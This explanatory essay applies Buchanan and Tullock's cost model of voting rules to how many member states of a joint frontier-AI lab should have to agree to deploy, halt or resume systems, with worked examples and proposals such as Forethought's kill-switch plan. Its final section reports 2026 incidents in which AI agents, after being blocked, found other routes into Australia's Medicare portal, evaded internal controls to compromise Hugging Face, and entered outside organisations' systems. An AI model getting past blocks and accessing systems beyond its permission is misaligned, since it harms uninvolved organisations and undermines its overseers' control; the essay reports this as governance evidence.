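# Decision costs and external costs in setting thresholds to deploy or halt frontier AI

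## What would a joint AI lab vote on, and what are the two costs of its voting rules?

A joint lab is a frontier AI project that several member states own and oversee, and whose main decisions they make by vote. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which need very large amounts of computing power to train. No such lab seems to be operating yet, but researchers have drafted charters for one, and in December 2026 seven European states launched a project that comes close. The members of a joint lab must set a threshold for each kind of decision, meaning the number or share of votes needed to pass it. In particular, they must decide how many of them have to agree before the lab deploys a new system, and how many are enough to halt one.

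*The Calculus of Consent* (1962) provides a well-known method from economics for choosing a voting threshold. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what rule people would pick at the constitutional stage, when a group's members choose their rules without yet knowing which side of later votes they will be on. They argued that every rule exposes a member to external costs, which are its losses from decisions that others take against its will, and decision costs, which are its losses from the effort of reaching agreement. A higher threshold reduces external costs but raises decision costs, and the rule to choose is the one with the smallest total. Buchanan and Tullock had citizens and their governments in mind, so the method needs some adapting for a handful of states and a technology whose harms nobody can estimate well.

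### Five decisions

A model gets its abilities in a training run, a computing job that can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. The members of a joint lab would first have to decide whether to start a run, and they might review it partway through and vote on whether to continue. Once the system is trained, they can deploy it, which means releasing it or putting it into use, even if only the lab's own engineers use it. To halt is to stop a training run or withdraw a system already in use. After a halt, the members would have to decide whether to resume.

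| Decision | What a successful vote does | What happens if the vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A training run begins | There is no run |
| Continue | The run goes on past a scheduled review | The run stops |
| Deploy | A trained system goes into use | The system stays on the shelf |
| Halt | A run stops, or a system leaves use | The run or the system carries on |
| Resume | The run or the system starts again | The halt lasts |

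Suppose the lab has *n* members with one vote each. The deployment threshold, *d*, is the number of members that must agree before a system goes into use, and the halting threshold, *h*, is the number whose votes are enough to halt. Any *n* − *d* + 1 members can therefore block deployment by not voting yes. With nine members and a deployment threshold of six, any four can block it.

The same four states may be unable to halt a system a month later. If three of them vote to deploy it and then change their minds, it will already be running, and a failed vote to halt will leave it running. They would need two more states to withdraw it if the halting threshold were six, but could do so alone if it were four. A threshold of four out of nine is a submajority rule, which lets fewer than half of the members trigger an action. Such rules seem strange for starting projects, because two rival minorities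 could each launch the one that the other opposes, but less strange for stopping them.

A vote to continue a training run and a vote to halt it decide the same question, but the first requires the run's supporters to gather enough votes, and the second requires its opponents to. If a charter requires six of nine votes at each scheduled review for a run to continue, four states can end the run at a review, even if a formal vote to halt requires more than four votes. Between reviews, those four states could not stop it. How easily a minority can stop a run therefore depends on how often reviews occur as well as on the halting threshold.

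The rule for resuming deserves as much attention as the rule for halting, because it determines how long a halt lasts. Suppose any one member can halt a system. If five of the nine members can vote to restart it the next morning, the member who halted it may get only a day's delay and a second look. If restarting takes six votes, any four members can prolong the halt indefinitely. A member would value the right to halt very differently under these two rules, even though the halting threshold is one vote in both cases.

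### External costs and decision costs

External costs are the losses a member expects from collective decisions taken against its will. Decision costs are the time, effort, concessions and lost opportunities a member expects from reaching agreement.

In an apartment building, for example, twelve owners share an old lift, and those on the upper floors want a new one. If seven votes are enough, the upper-floor owners can approve it and make the ground-floor owners, who never use the lift, pay part of the bill. That share is an external cost to the ground-floor owners. If all twelve must sign, nobody pays for a lift against their will, but the last owner to sign may notice how much the others need the signature and ask them to pay for new windows too. Such an owner is a holdout, a member who withholds a needed vote to win concessions. Paying for the windows is a decision cost to the other owners,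 as are the evening meetings and the months of climbing stairs in the meantime.

In a joint lab, more money is at stake and the harms are harder to foresee. Imagine nine states have trained a system that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Five want to release it so that companies can repair their code. The other four run their hospitals and power networks on old software, and they fear that criminals will exploit the flaws before they are repaired. If five votes suffice, the release goes ahead and the four bear a risk they voted against. The damage they can expect from it is an external cost. If all nine must agree, the four can block the release. But one of them may not be very worried, and may offer its vote in return for a data centre on its territory. The talks could take half a year, during which companies go without the tool and a competing lab may release something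 similar.

Both are expected costs, which a member estimates before the votes take place. If a state sees a one-in-twenty chance of losing a vote on a release that would cost it €10 billion, it should count €500 million in external costs for that vote. It does not need to know which release this will be. At the constitutional stage, it cannot know that, or whether it will be in the worried minority or the impatient majority.

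The definition of external costs has two limits. It excludes the losses of a state that votes for a deployment and then suffers from it, because that state made a mistake and the others imposed nothing on it. It also covers only members. Economists often use "external cost" for harm to bystanders, such as smoke drifting from a factory over a neighbouring town. Here the bystanders would be all the countries outside the lab, and a member counts their losses only as far as it cares about them. A lab of seven or nine states leaves out most of the world's population, so a threshold that minimises the members' costs may be bad for everyone else.

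### The European Future AI Initiative

The closest thing to a joint lab now in preparation is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which the European Commission and the governments of Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes a non-profit research lab based on open science that will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the chip maker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to contribute 100 million hours of processor time a year on public computers, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab is expected to start operating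 in the second quarter of 2027.

As of early December 2026, the founders do not appear to have published rules for how the seven states will vote. The lab is to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that EU law provides for digital projects several member states run together, and the consortium still needs approval. It is also unclear whether the private partners, who supply much of the money, will have votes on deployment. If they do, EFAI will fit the definition of a joint lab only loosely. The project has moved quickly, and its voting rules may not exist yet. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, reported for the news service MLex that in February 2026 the funding, location and leadership of what seems to be the same project, then called the European Frontier AI initiative, were all still undecided.

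The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, has advised the founders of the European project to govern "with agility on all levels". CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* recommends a mix of technical and political people on the board and a move away from consensus, citing the "cautionary tales" of earlier European ventures without naming them. This argument is about decision costs, and it may well be right about them. But a member that gives up its veto also wants to know what the others could then do to it, and it would have much less to fear from a lab that only publishes research papers than from one that releases powerful systems.

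*Building CERN for AI*, another proposal from the think tank CFG, provides for two independent expert boards, one of them for scaling and deployment. The boards would advise, but the member countries would keep ultimate control. The members would at first be the states of the EU and the European Economic Area and partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Advice on what a deployment might do should help members estimate its external costs more accurately, but it would not stop the others from outvoting a member that objects.

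### Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, goes into much more detail and includes a plain-English draft treaty in its appendix. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people do, and do it more cheaply. Forethought models its proposed organisation, "Intelsat for AGI", on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that a group of states founded in 1964. It expects many of the specifics to be wrong and offers them so that others have something definite to criticise.

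The plan has nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the production of advanced chips. Countries vote in proportion to their equity. The United States gets 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, and 10% is reserved for countries that agree to stop training frontier models. Later joiners can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies may also buy equity, but they receive no votes.

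Most decisions take a simple majority, so the United States can carry them alone. Forethought accepts this because it makes the project more acceptable to Washington and lets the project decide faster. Major decisions require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine). These include deployment, the basic aims to which the developers align the AI, and any release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone with a copy run it). Any four founders can therefore block a deployment, even though four founders other than the United States hold at most 15% of the votes.

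Forethought's reasons are essentially Buchanan and Tullock's, though it does not use their terms. Its note lists tighter constraints on any single country's power as one advantage of an international project over a purely American one. It lists more bureaucracy, which could mean falling behind competitors, as one drawback. The plan prioritises speed in ordinary business and protection in the few decisions where a member has most to lose.

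The draft treaty in the appendix gives the founders less protection than the rest of the document does. It requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions and drops the requirement that six founders agree. The United States would then need just under 15 percentage points more, which later joiners could supply, to deploy a system over the objections of every other founder. The difference may be an oversight, since Forethought presents the document as unfinished. But without the six-founder requirement, a country like New Zealand would lose most of its say over deployment.

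The rules cover stopping in less detail than starting. Neither version of the list of major decisions includes halting a training run or withdrawing a deployed system. The draft treaty assigns all unlisted decisions to a simple majority of vote share, which on a literal reading covers halting. The United States could then order any halt by itself, and the other members could not order one without its support. But enforcing the organisation's agreements is a major decision, so a halt in response to a breach might need a two-thirds majority. The project also has to follow a responsible scaling policy, a written plan that ties further development to specified safeguards, which the members adopt by a supermajority. That policy could contain conditions under which a run stops without a new vote. These provisions are surprisingly thin, given that Forethought counts the ability to pause for even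 a few months during very fast progress among the project's main benefits.

The plan has another, physical way of stopping. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought wants the switches to guard against defection by the United States, such as an attempt to seize the data centres once AGI exists.

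The main text does not specify whether one leader can use a kill switch alone or several must act together. In the first case the halting threshold is one out of nine, and in the second it could be anything up to nine. The text also leaves unclear whether a switch shuts down one site or the whole project, and whether a leader may use it out of worry about a dangerous system when no member has defected. It has no rule on who may turn the machines back on. The draft treaty has no clause on kill switches, so a government that used one could not cite a right to do so. Switches that every leader can reach may still deter a seizure, which is their purpose, but they look much less reliable as a way to stop a dangerous training run, because a leader unsure of the legality may hesitate too long.

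A technical safeguard would also back up the six-of-nine rule for deployment. If engineers can make it work, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founding member a part, so that decryption would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Four founders could then block the use of a model by withholding their parts, without having to trust the others to respect a lost vote. The safeguard would do little for a founder that changed its mind after deployment, because the machines running the system would already hold the decrypted weights.

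In this design, deployment requires broad agreement, but one large state can force a halt, or, on one reading of the kill switches, any single founder can. This difference seems to come from worries about the United States rather than from a considered view of how many members should be able to halt.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The difference between the two is more deliberate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty proposed in November by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, states would stop the advance towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They would restrict what anyone may train and check that nobody cheats, rather than run a lab together.

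The treaty measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much by the researchers' own figures. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would seek approval for outside runs only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times this treaty's upper limit.

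An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and others can join later. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent to a change, which is another decision-cost argument. The full draft reportedly requires consensus for the council's proactive decisions, which gives each state a veto in a council of two. A technical body can reportedly pause a training run, and its head can tighten the limits at once for thirty days. If so, training can be stopped without waiting for either government, but the council's proactive decisions need the consent of both. The thirty-day limit also caps how long one official can bind the members without their consent.

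A joint lab could borrow this arrangement, in which an expert body halts first and member states vote afterwards, but the costs might differ. States that sign a treaty against superintelligence have already decided that they would rather wait, possibly for decades, so an unnecessary pause takes little from them that they had not given up by signing. The members of a joint lab have put in money and computing power because they want the systems, and each month of a mistaken halt delays something they have paid for. They would therefore have reason to ask for a higher halting threshold, or an easier way to resume, than the parties to a ban would.

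## How does the two-cost model pick a voting threshold?

Buchanan and Tullock show how to find the threshold with the smallest total cost in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, chapter 6 of *The Calculus of Consent*. In chapter 7, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they explain why unanimity has a special place in their model. Their argument uses no numbers and depends on the shapes of the two cost curves. Other shapes can lead to very different thresholds.

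Each curve is for one member and one class of decisions, such as all the deployments a lab will ever vote on. The member adds up the losses it expects over the whole series, discounting future losses to present value.

### The external-cost curve

The external-cost curve is highest at its start, where any single member can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town that pays for road repairs out of a property tax and lets any resident order them. Residents pay only a small share of the bill for their own street, so they order too many repairs and everybody's taxes go up. This rule is worse than giving one commissioner the job, because then only one person can spend the town's money. It may even be worse than leaving people to act privately, since property law limits what neighbours can do to each other much more than what a government can do to them. In a joint lab with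 nine member states, the same rule would let any one of them deploy a system in the name of all, so the state most eager to deploy could decide for the other eight.

If any two members must agree, fewer decisions will go against a given member, and if three must agree, fewer still. The curve keeps falling and reaches zero at unanimity, because a member with a veto will not let the others do something that it expects to harm it. (It may still lose from what the group fails to do.)

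Any threshold short of unanimity leaves some external costs, even when collective action is a clear improvement. Buchanan and Tullock's example is an oil field where several companies drill into the same underground pool. A company with modern equipment would welcome a common limit on drilling, but a majority of companies with older machines may set quotas that favor themselves. The modern company may be better off than with no limit, but it still bears a cost from quotas it voted against.

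Unanimity does not require every member to benefit directly, because the winners can compensate the losers. If a factory's smoke dirties the houses around it, the residents can pay a tax that subsidises equipment to clean the smoke, and both sides can vote for the scheme. In the earlier example, the five states that wanted to release a tool for finding security flaws could pay for the other four to repair their hospital systems first. If the release is worth more to the five than it costs the four, there is some payment that all nine would accept.

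### The decision-cost curve

If agreeing on payments took no time or effort, a group member in Buchanan and Tullock's model would always choose unanimity. Decision costs are the only reason in the model to accept a lower threshold. They start low and rise gently as the threshold increases, then steeply near unanimity, where nobody can replace a member who holds out for more. Buchanan and Tullock also count the value of agreements the group never reaches as a decision cost, and they thought the total might approach infinity in a large group that needs everyone's consent.

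The curve describes one group of fixed size under different thresholds, so it does not show what happens when a group grows. Collecting six votes out of nine should be easier than six out of six, because the larger group can reach six even if three members refuse.

The best threshold is the one that minimizes the sum of external costs and decision costs. Economists often state this condition in terms of marginal costs, which are the changes in cost from requiring one more vote. *A model and the behavioral implications of the calculus of consent* (Kim and Park, 2020) describes the best threshold as the point where the marginal external cost, ignoring its minus sign, equals the marginal decision cost. Because votes are whole numbers, a lab can usually apply a simpler rule and keep raising the threshold as long as the next vote reduces external costs by more than it increases decision costs.

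### Nine members voting on deployment

Suppose a lab has nine members and requires *k* votes for deployment. One member estimates its external costs at 100(1 − *k*/9)² and its decision costs at 40(*k*/9)⁴. The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary, but the curves have the shapes that Buchanan and Tullock expected. The last two columns of the table compare each threshold with the one just below it, and all figures are rounded.

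| Votes needed (*k*) | External costs | Decision costs | Total | External costs saved by the extra vote | Decision costs added by the extra vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30.9 | 1.6 | 32.4 | 13.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 23.6 | 11.1 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 11.1 | 7.9 | **19.0** | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 14.6 | 19.6 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 3.7 | 10.3 |
| 9 | 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 1.2 | 15.0 |

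Six votes give the lowest total cost, so this member would want a deployment threshold of *d* = 6. Moving from five votes to six lowers external costs by 8.6 and raises decision costs by 4.1. Moving from six to seven lowers external costs by 6.2 but raises decision costs by 6.7, so the total rises slightly. If the lab could require fractions of a vote, the total would be lowest at about 6.4, where external costs fall as fast as decision costs rise.

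*The Rule of Unanimity* also does the calculation with gains instead of losses. A threshold of six reduces external costs from 100 to 11.1, a gain of 88.9. Subtracting decision costs of 7.9 leaves a net gain of 81, the highest of any threshold. Both versions must pick the same threshold, because the net gain is always 100 minus the sum of the two costs.

How much the best threshold changes depends on which estimate is wrong. If the decision-cost curve kept its shape but decision costs at unanimity were below about 37 instead of 40, seven votes would be best. Five would be best only if those costs exceeded 84. Unanimity, which would give this member a veto, would be best only if they were below about 3.3.

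The total also matters for whether a state should join at all. Suppose a state expects to lose 25 if each of the nine states decides for itself what to deploy. It would do better under a joint vote with a threshold of five, six or seven. At four, the others could impose too much on it, and at eight or nine, the decision costs would outweigh the protection. Buchanan and Tullock criticised scholars for judging collective action as if everyone had consented to it. A state can reasonably support a joint project under one voting rule and reject it under another.

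Forethought's plan also requires six of nine founders to approve a deployment, but the match is a coincidence. The two-cost model would support that threshold only for founders whose own estimates were roughly similar to these.

Kim and Park derive the curves from a simple model of voting in which each of 100 voters has an even chance of supporting a proposal. External costs are the expected number of opponents when the proposal passes. Decision costs are the expected number of more people supporters would have to persuade when it fails. Both are divided by the size of the group, and their total is lowest when the threshold is 58 votes. In fuller versions of the model, the best threshold rises to 64 when external costs weigh ten times as much and drops to 54 when agreement becomes harder.

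For nine voters, Kim and Park's basic formula gives a best threshold of six, and a tenfold weight on external costs raises it to eight. As a share of the votes, that is a much bigger increase than from 58 to 64 among 100 voters. When 100 voters decide independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, support rarely strays far from 50, so a threshold in the sixties already blocks nearly everything. With nine voters, the share in favor varies more. But states do not vote at random, and several of them may change their minds together.

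Some experimental evidence suggests that people adjust thresholds as the model predicts. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, put 85 participants into groups of five. Each group had to agree on a point on a grid, and members lost money according to how far it lay from their own favourite point. The group also paid a fee for each vote the proposer asked to see. Before each round, members chose how many votes an agreement would need. They wanted 2.18 votes on average when distance was cheap and votes were expensive, and 3.66 when distance was expensive and votes were cheap.

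The fee affected the threshold more than the distance penalty did. With a fee of $2 per vote, a fivefold increase in the distance penalty raised the average threshold only from 2.18 to 2.31. With a fee of 50 cents, the same increase raised it from 2.78 to 3.66. Participants seem to have cared about protection mainly when it was cheap. They also knew both costs exactly, but the founders of a joint lab will not.

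### Different decisions need different thresholds

A group that uses one voting rule for everything has no constitution in Buchanan and Tullock's sense. They expected members to want several rules because the cost curves differ between kinds of decision, which they sorted into two broad categories.

One category covers decisions that change people's established rights, especially property rights. External costs stay high under almost every threshold and drop sharply only near unanimity, because even a large majority might take something a member cannot bear to lose. Decision costs matter little by comparison. For example, a city that wants to change the permitted use of one plot of land may need the consent of nearly all the owners nearby. Without that much protection, a member may prefer that the group not make the decision at all.

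The other category covers most of what governments do, such as schooling, fire safety, policing and mosquito control. People are worse off when these are left to private choice, and they can usually bear being outvoted on them. The external-cost curve falls more steadily here, decision costs affect the choice of threshold, and the best threshold lies somewhere in the middle.

A joint lab could face both kinds. The deployment example is of the second kind. Publishing a model's weights may be of the first, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose a member's external costs from publication are 100(1 − (*k*/9)⁶). They would still be 91 at six votes and 51 at eight, reaching zero only at nine. With the same decision costs as before, the totals are 99 at six votes, 76 at eight and 40 at nine. This member should insist on unanimity for publishing weights, even though it would accept six votes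 for deployment. Forethought puts both decisions under the same rule. That rule looks too lax for publishing weights if the external costs are similar to these.

Other decisions do little harm to anyone. Hoffer and Niederjohn point out that a university department does not need the consent of most of its staff to buy a pot of coffee. A lab might vote on which outside researchers can study an old model. If the external-cost curve for this kind of decision starts at 20 instead of 100, the total cost is 7.73 at four votes and 7.76 at five, so four of nine would narrowly be the best threshold.

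The institutions around a vote can also change the best threshold. Buchanan and Tullock saw user fees and taxes on those who benefit as substitutes for a higher threshold, because they make it harder for a majority to make everyone else pay for its decisions. A joint lab could set up a fund to compensate members harmed by a deployment. If the fund reduced external costs by more than about 53% and bargaining costs stayed the same, five votes would be enough in the deployment example.

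This does not mean a lab should have a separate threshold for every kind of vote. Buchanan and Tullock expected members to save something by using one rule for many activities. More categories also mean more arguments about which one a decision belongs to. A state that cannot get six votes for a deployment would be tempted to call it a research trial if trials needed only four.

### Why simple majority is not special

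Unanimity has special standing in this model because it is the only rule that removes external costs entirely. A majority such as five of nine is one possible threshold among many, and Buchanan and Tullock saw no general reason to prefer 51% of the votes to 49%. They thought groups use majority rule as a practical measure, because full agreement takes too much effort.

The two-cost model assumes unanimity at the constitutional stage, when members choose the voting rule. Nine states could all sign a charter that lets six of them outvote the other three. Each would accept that it may lose some votes because it expects endless bargaining to do it more harm. Signing shows that each state preferred the rule to having no agreement, though some later decisions may still be bad for it. Unanimous agreement on the rule relies on the states not knowing whether they will usually be in the majority or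 the minority.

Simple majority would be special only if one of the curves bent sharply at the halfway point. The economist Dennis Mueller proposed a reason for such a bend. *The Value of Formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan, 2013) illustrates it with an assembly of 100 people and a threshold of 40. A tax to repair the streets passes with 43 votes, and then a proposal to cancel the repairs passes with 45. Any threshold of half the votes or fewer allows such reversals, so Mueller assigned those thresholds an extra decision cost, which often makes a bare majority the best choice.

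Dougherty and colleagues reply that some low thresholds work in only one direction. Four of the nine justices on the US Supreme Court can agree to hear a case, and the other five cannot then cancel the hearing. No contradiction arises, so Mueller's extra cost does not apply. That cost would not change the best threshold in the deployment example, where four votes already give a much higher total than six. It could change the best threshold for the vote on outside researchers, where the total for four votes is only 0.03 lower than for five. If a later vote of four could reverse the first, even a small extra cost would make five the better threshold.

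### Curves with other shapes

The deployment example has a best threshold in the middle because both cost curves are convex, meaning that each additional vote required reduces external costs by less than the one before and raises decision costs by more. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (Nguyen, 2024) shows how much this result depends on the assumption of convexity. If both curves are strictly convex, their sum is too, and it has a single lowest point.

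This point can be at unanimity, so Nguyen slightly overstates the case in saying that it must lie between the two ends. If decision costs at unanimity in the deployment example drop from 40 to 3, the curves remain convex, but unanimity becomes the best threshold. With convex curves, if requiring the last vote reduces external costs by more than it raises decision costs, so does requiring each earlier vote, and unanimity has the lowest total cost.

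If both curves are concave, or dome-shaped, their sum is too, so the total cost is lowest at one end of the range of thresholds. External costs have this shape in Buchanan and Tullock's category of decisions about rights, where most of the protection comes with the last few votes. Nguyen suggests that decision costs might have it too, if undecided voters are easier to persuade once many others have agreed. A government might well follow its allies, though the last one to join could also become a holdout.

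When both cost curves are concave, a member only has to compare the two ends of the threshold range, because every threshold in between is worse than the better end. One end is unanimity, where only decision costs remain. The other is a threshold of zero, which Nguyen treats as leaving the matter to private choice. If private choice costs a member 100, it should want unanimity if that costs 40, and no collective decision if unanimity costs 120. A charter drafter who compromises between a state that wants a veto and a state that wants no joint vote could therefore produce a rule that each likes less than the other's preferred rule.

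Nguyen's real-world example of unanimity is less convincing. He cites the near-unanimous votes of ruling Communist parties, whose members can lose their careers by opposing the official line. Someone who votes yes under that pressure may still expect harm, so external costs fall to zero at unanimity only if members can safely refuse.

Dougherty and colleagues find that the external-cost curve can be flat in places and can even rise as the threshold increases. They simulated votes among 100 people who gain or lose different amounts from a proposal. In one balanced case, 35 people tend to lose, 35 tend to gain and the other 30 are evenly divided. With thresholds below 45, the proposal nearly always passes and external costs stay roughly level. External costs fall sharply between 45 and 55, and above 55 the proposal nearly always fails. Any threshold above about 60 protects people as well as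 unanimity does. In a single vote that allows no amendments, a member may gain nothing by insisting on unanimity.

The results change when a failed proposal can return in a new form. If each version is better for everyone and decision costs are low, the best threshold for a typical voter is 95 when proposals improve quickly and 82 when they improve slowly. In another simulation, each new version helps half the voters and hurts the other half more than the previous version did. Raising the threshold from 40 to 50 then increases external costs, because the assembly rejects the mild early versions and passes a harsher one later. Any threshold up to 37 is better.

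A joint lab could have the same problem. Suppose four states oppose a system because it threatens their industries, and they block it. A year later, the lab builds a stronger system that threatens those industries more but offers the other members so much that one of the four changes sides. The three that still object would have been better off losing the first vote. A higher threshold protects a minority only if it also blocks the later versions, or if the lab makes them less harmful before it tries again.

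Finally, the model may not identify a single best threshold. Nguyen describes a case in which winning over one more reluctant voter costs exactly as much as the policy would have cost that voter. Each extra vote then raises decision costs by as much as it lowers external costs, so the total stays the same and every threshold is equally good. Nguyen does not think this is realistic, but other cost curves can produce ties between several thresholds. The group then has to choose on other grounds, such as its wider aims or a moral standard, or bargain again over the rule.

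Near-ties are more likely, and they have much the same effect. In the deployment example, the cost is 19.0 with a threshold of six votes and 19.6 with seven, a gap that is probably much smaller than the error in any government's estimates. If one of the nine states could get the charter through its parliament only with a threshold of seven, the others would lose very little by agreeing to it.

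## What can a deployment cost members who voted against it?

The deployment example used invented figures for external costs. To estimate the expected external cost of a real deployment, a government would multiply the chance that the other members approve a harmful system over its objection by the total harm the system would do and by its own country's share of that harm. If the government puts the chance at 5%, the harm at €200 billion and its country's share at 8%, the expected cost is €800 million.

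The deployment threshold mainly affects the chance. The size of the harm depends more on the system and on how the lab releases it, and the share depends on which countries are vulnerable. But the share also affects the chance. If damage would fall evenly on all members, those who vote yes have a reason to be careful because they expect to suffer too. If it would fall mostly on a few states with old hospital software, the others have less reason to be careful, and those few should expect to lose more votes.

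### One eager member

External costs are highest under the rule in Buchanan and Tullock's road-repair example, the "any person" rule, which lets any single member commit the whole group. Suppose a release would earn one member of a nine-state lab €2 billion and do €9 billion of damage, spread evenly among all nine. That member would go ahead because it would still gain €1 billion after bearing its share of the damage, while the other eight would lose €8 billion between them.

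In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock call it dictatorship when one named person decides. Whoever expects to be that person foresees no external costs. Forethought's plan is close to a dictatorship on ordinary decisions, because the United States has 52% of the votes. The other founders have to worry about what one government wants, which is bad for them but better than having to worry about what eight governments want.

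The road-repair example relies on self-interest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that members who care only about the common good would have a similar problem. Each has to estimate whether a release would do more good than harm, and some will be too optimistic. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic estimate decides the matter. With nine members, that estimate is usually too high even if the average is about right. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and overpay.

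In their model, an initiative has a true value *V*\*, and each of *N* agents sees that value plus an independent random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, an agent mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*). The probability that at least one agent does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single agent then has a 16% chance of approving the initiative. The chance that at least one agent approves it is about 50% with four agents and 79% with nine.

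With a higher threshold, a less optimistic member decides the outcome. In a lab with nine members, the member with the median estimate decides if five must agree, and the member with the lowest estimate decides if all nine must. The table applies the model to a lab of this size. Its last column shows the chance that the harmful system passes although a particular member voted no, which is the chance that matters for external costs.

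| Votes needed | Chance that the harmful system passes | Chance that it passes over a given member's no vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 63% |
| 2 | 43% | 31% |
| 3 | 16% | 10% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 0.09% | 0.03% |

These chances fall much faster than the external costs in the deployment example, where a fifth of the cost remained at five votes. The main reason is that the model assumes independent errors. Members of a joint lab would probably read the same test results, written by the same staff. If half the variance of each member's error came from a common source, six of nine would approve the harmful system about 6% of the time, rather than 0.09%. If all of it did, the chance would be 16% at every threshold. No member would then vote no, so the loss would not count as an external cost, but it would still occur. A lab whose members all rely on one safety report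 may gain more from a second, separate evaluation than from requiring a seventh vote.

The model also measures harm relative to the members' uncertainty. If a release's harm were three times the typical error in a member's estimate, there would be only a 1.2% chance that at least one of nine members approved it. But an enormous harm counts as small on this scale if nobody can estimate it well, and AI may produce harms of that kind.

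Vetoes create the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. For a release with a true value of +1, at least six of nine members would agree 96% of the time, but all nine would agree only 21% of the time. The curse is therefore an argument against very low thresholds, but it doesn't support requiring unanimity.

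A member that can act alone could correct for the unilateralist's curse by requiring a higher estimate of an initiative's value before acting. In one version of the model, where the average initiative is worth nothing, the best policy is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents and above 1 if there are four. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this calculation in practice, and suggest a majority vote as one alternative. In their five-agent example, it does almost as well as perfect knowledge would.

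Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history does not clearly support their case for deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply to their paper, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures may have kept unilateral action too rare in the past. Their answer seems adequate for a joint lab. A government with the power to release a system in the name of nine states is very different from a lone dissident, and the lab could protect whistleblowers without giving every member that power.

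### Harm to outsiders in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved organisations that had no say in how an AI company used its systems. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) describes the best documented one. On 18 June, a research team at OpenAI had an internal model gather information online about public spending on medicine. After repeated blocks, the model tried other routes and entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. It reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

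The direct harm appears to have been small. The portal holds spending data and other statistics, and Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence that the incident had affected any individual. But Australia had to pay for a forensic investigation and a task force drawn from several agencies. OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, when it emailed a public mailbox.

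OpenAI later apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* treats the breach as an early example of the risks and governance problems of advanced AI.

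In July, OpenAI models evaded internal controls and compromised a live system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta then admitted to similar incidents. In Anthropic's cases, Claude models entered the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests in which those organisations had not agreed to take part. Anthropic's assessment, published in September, explains that the models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

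By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A notice does not mean that a security incident occurred, Huamani and Burke (2026) report for the Associated Press in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. OpenAI found, for example, that its agents had accessed only public information on two US Securities and Exchange Commission websites. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes more serious incidents involving financial, medical and government data, two of which the company rated "critical". OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them.

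The incidents are good evidence that harm can fall on parties without a vote, but they are little help in estimating how often it will, because that would require knowing how many times agents ran without trouble. Even a long list of small breaches does not give the probability of a catastrophe, because a system that gets past a website's blocks would need many other abilities, and many more opportunities, to cause one.

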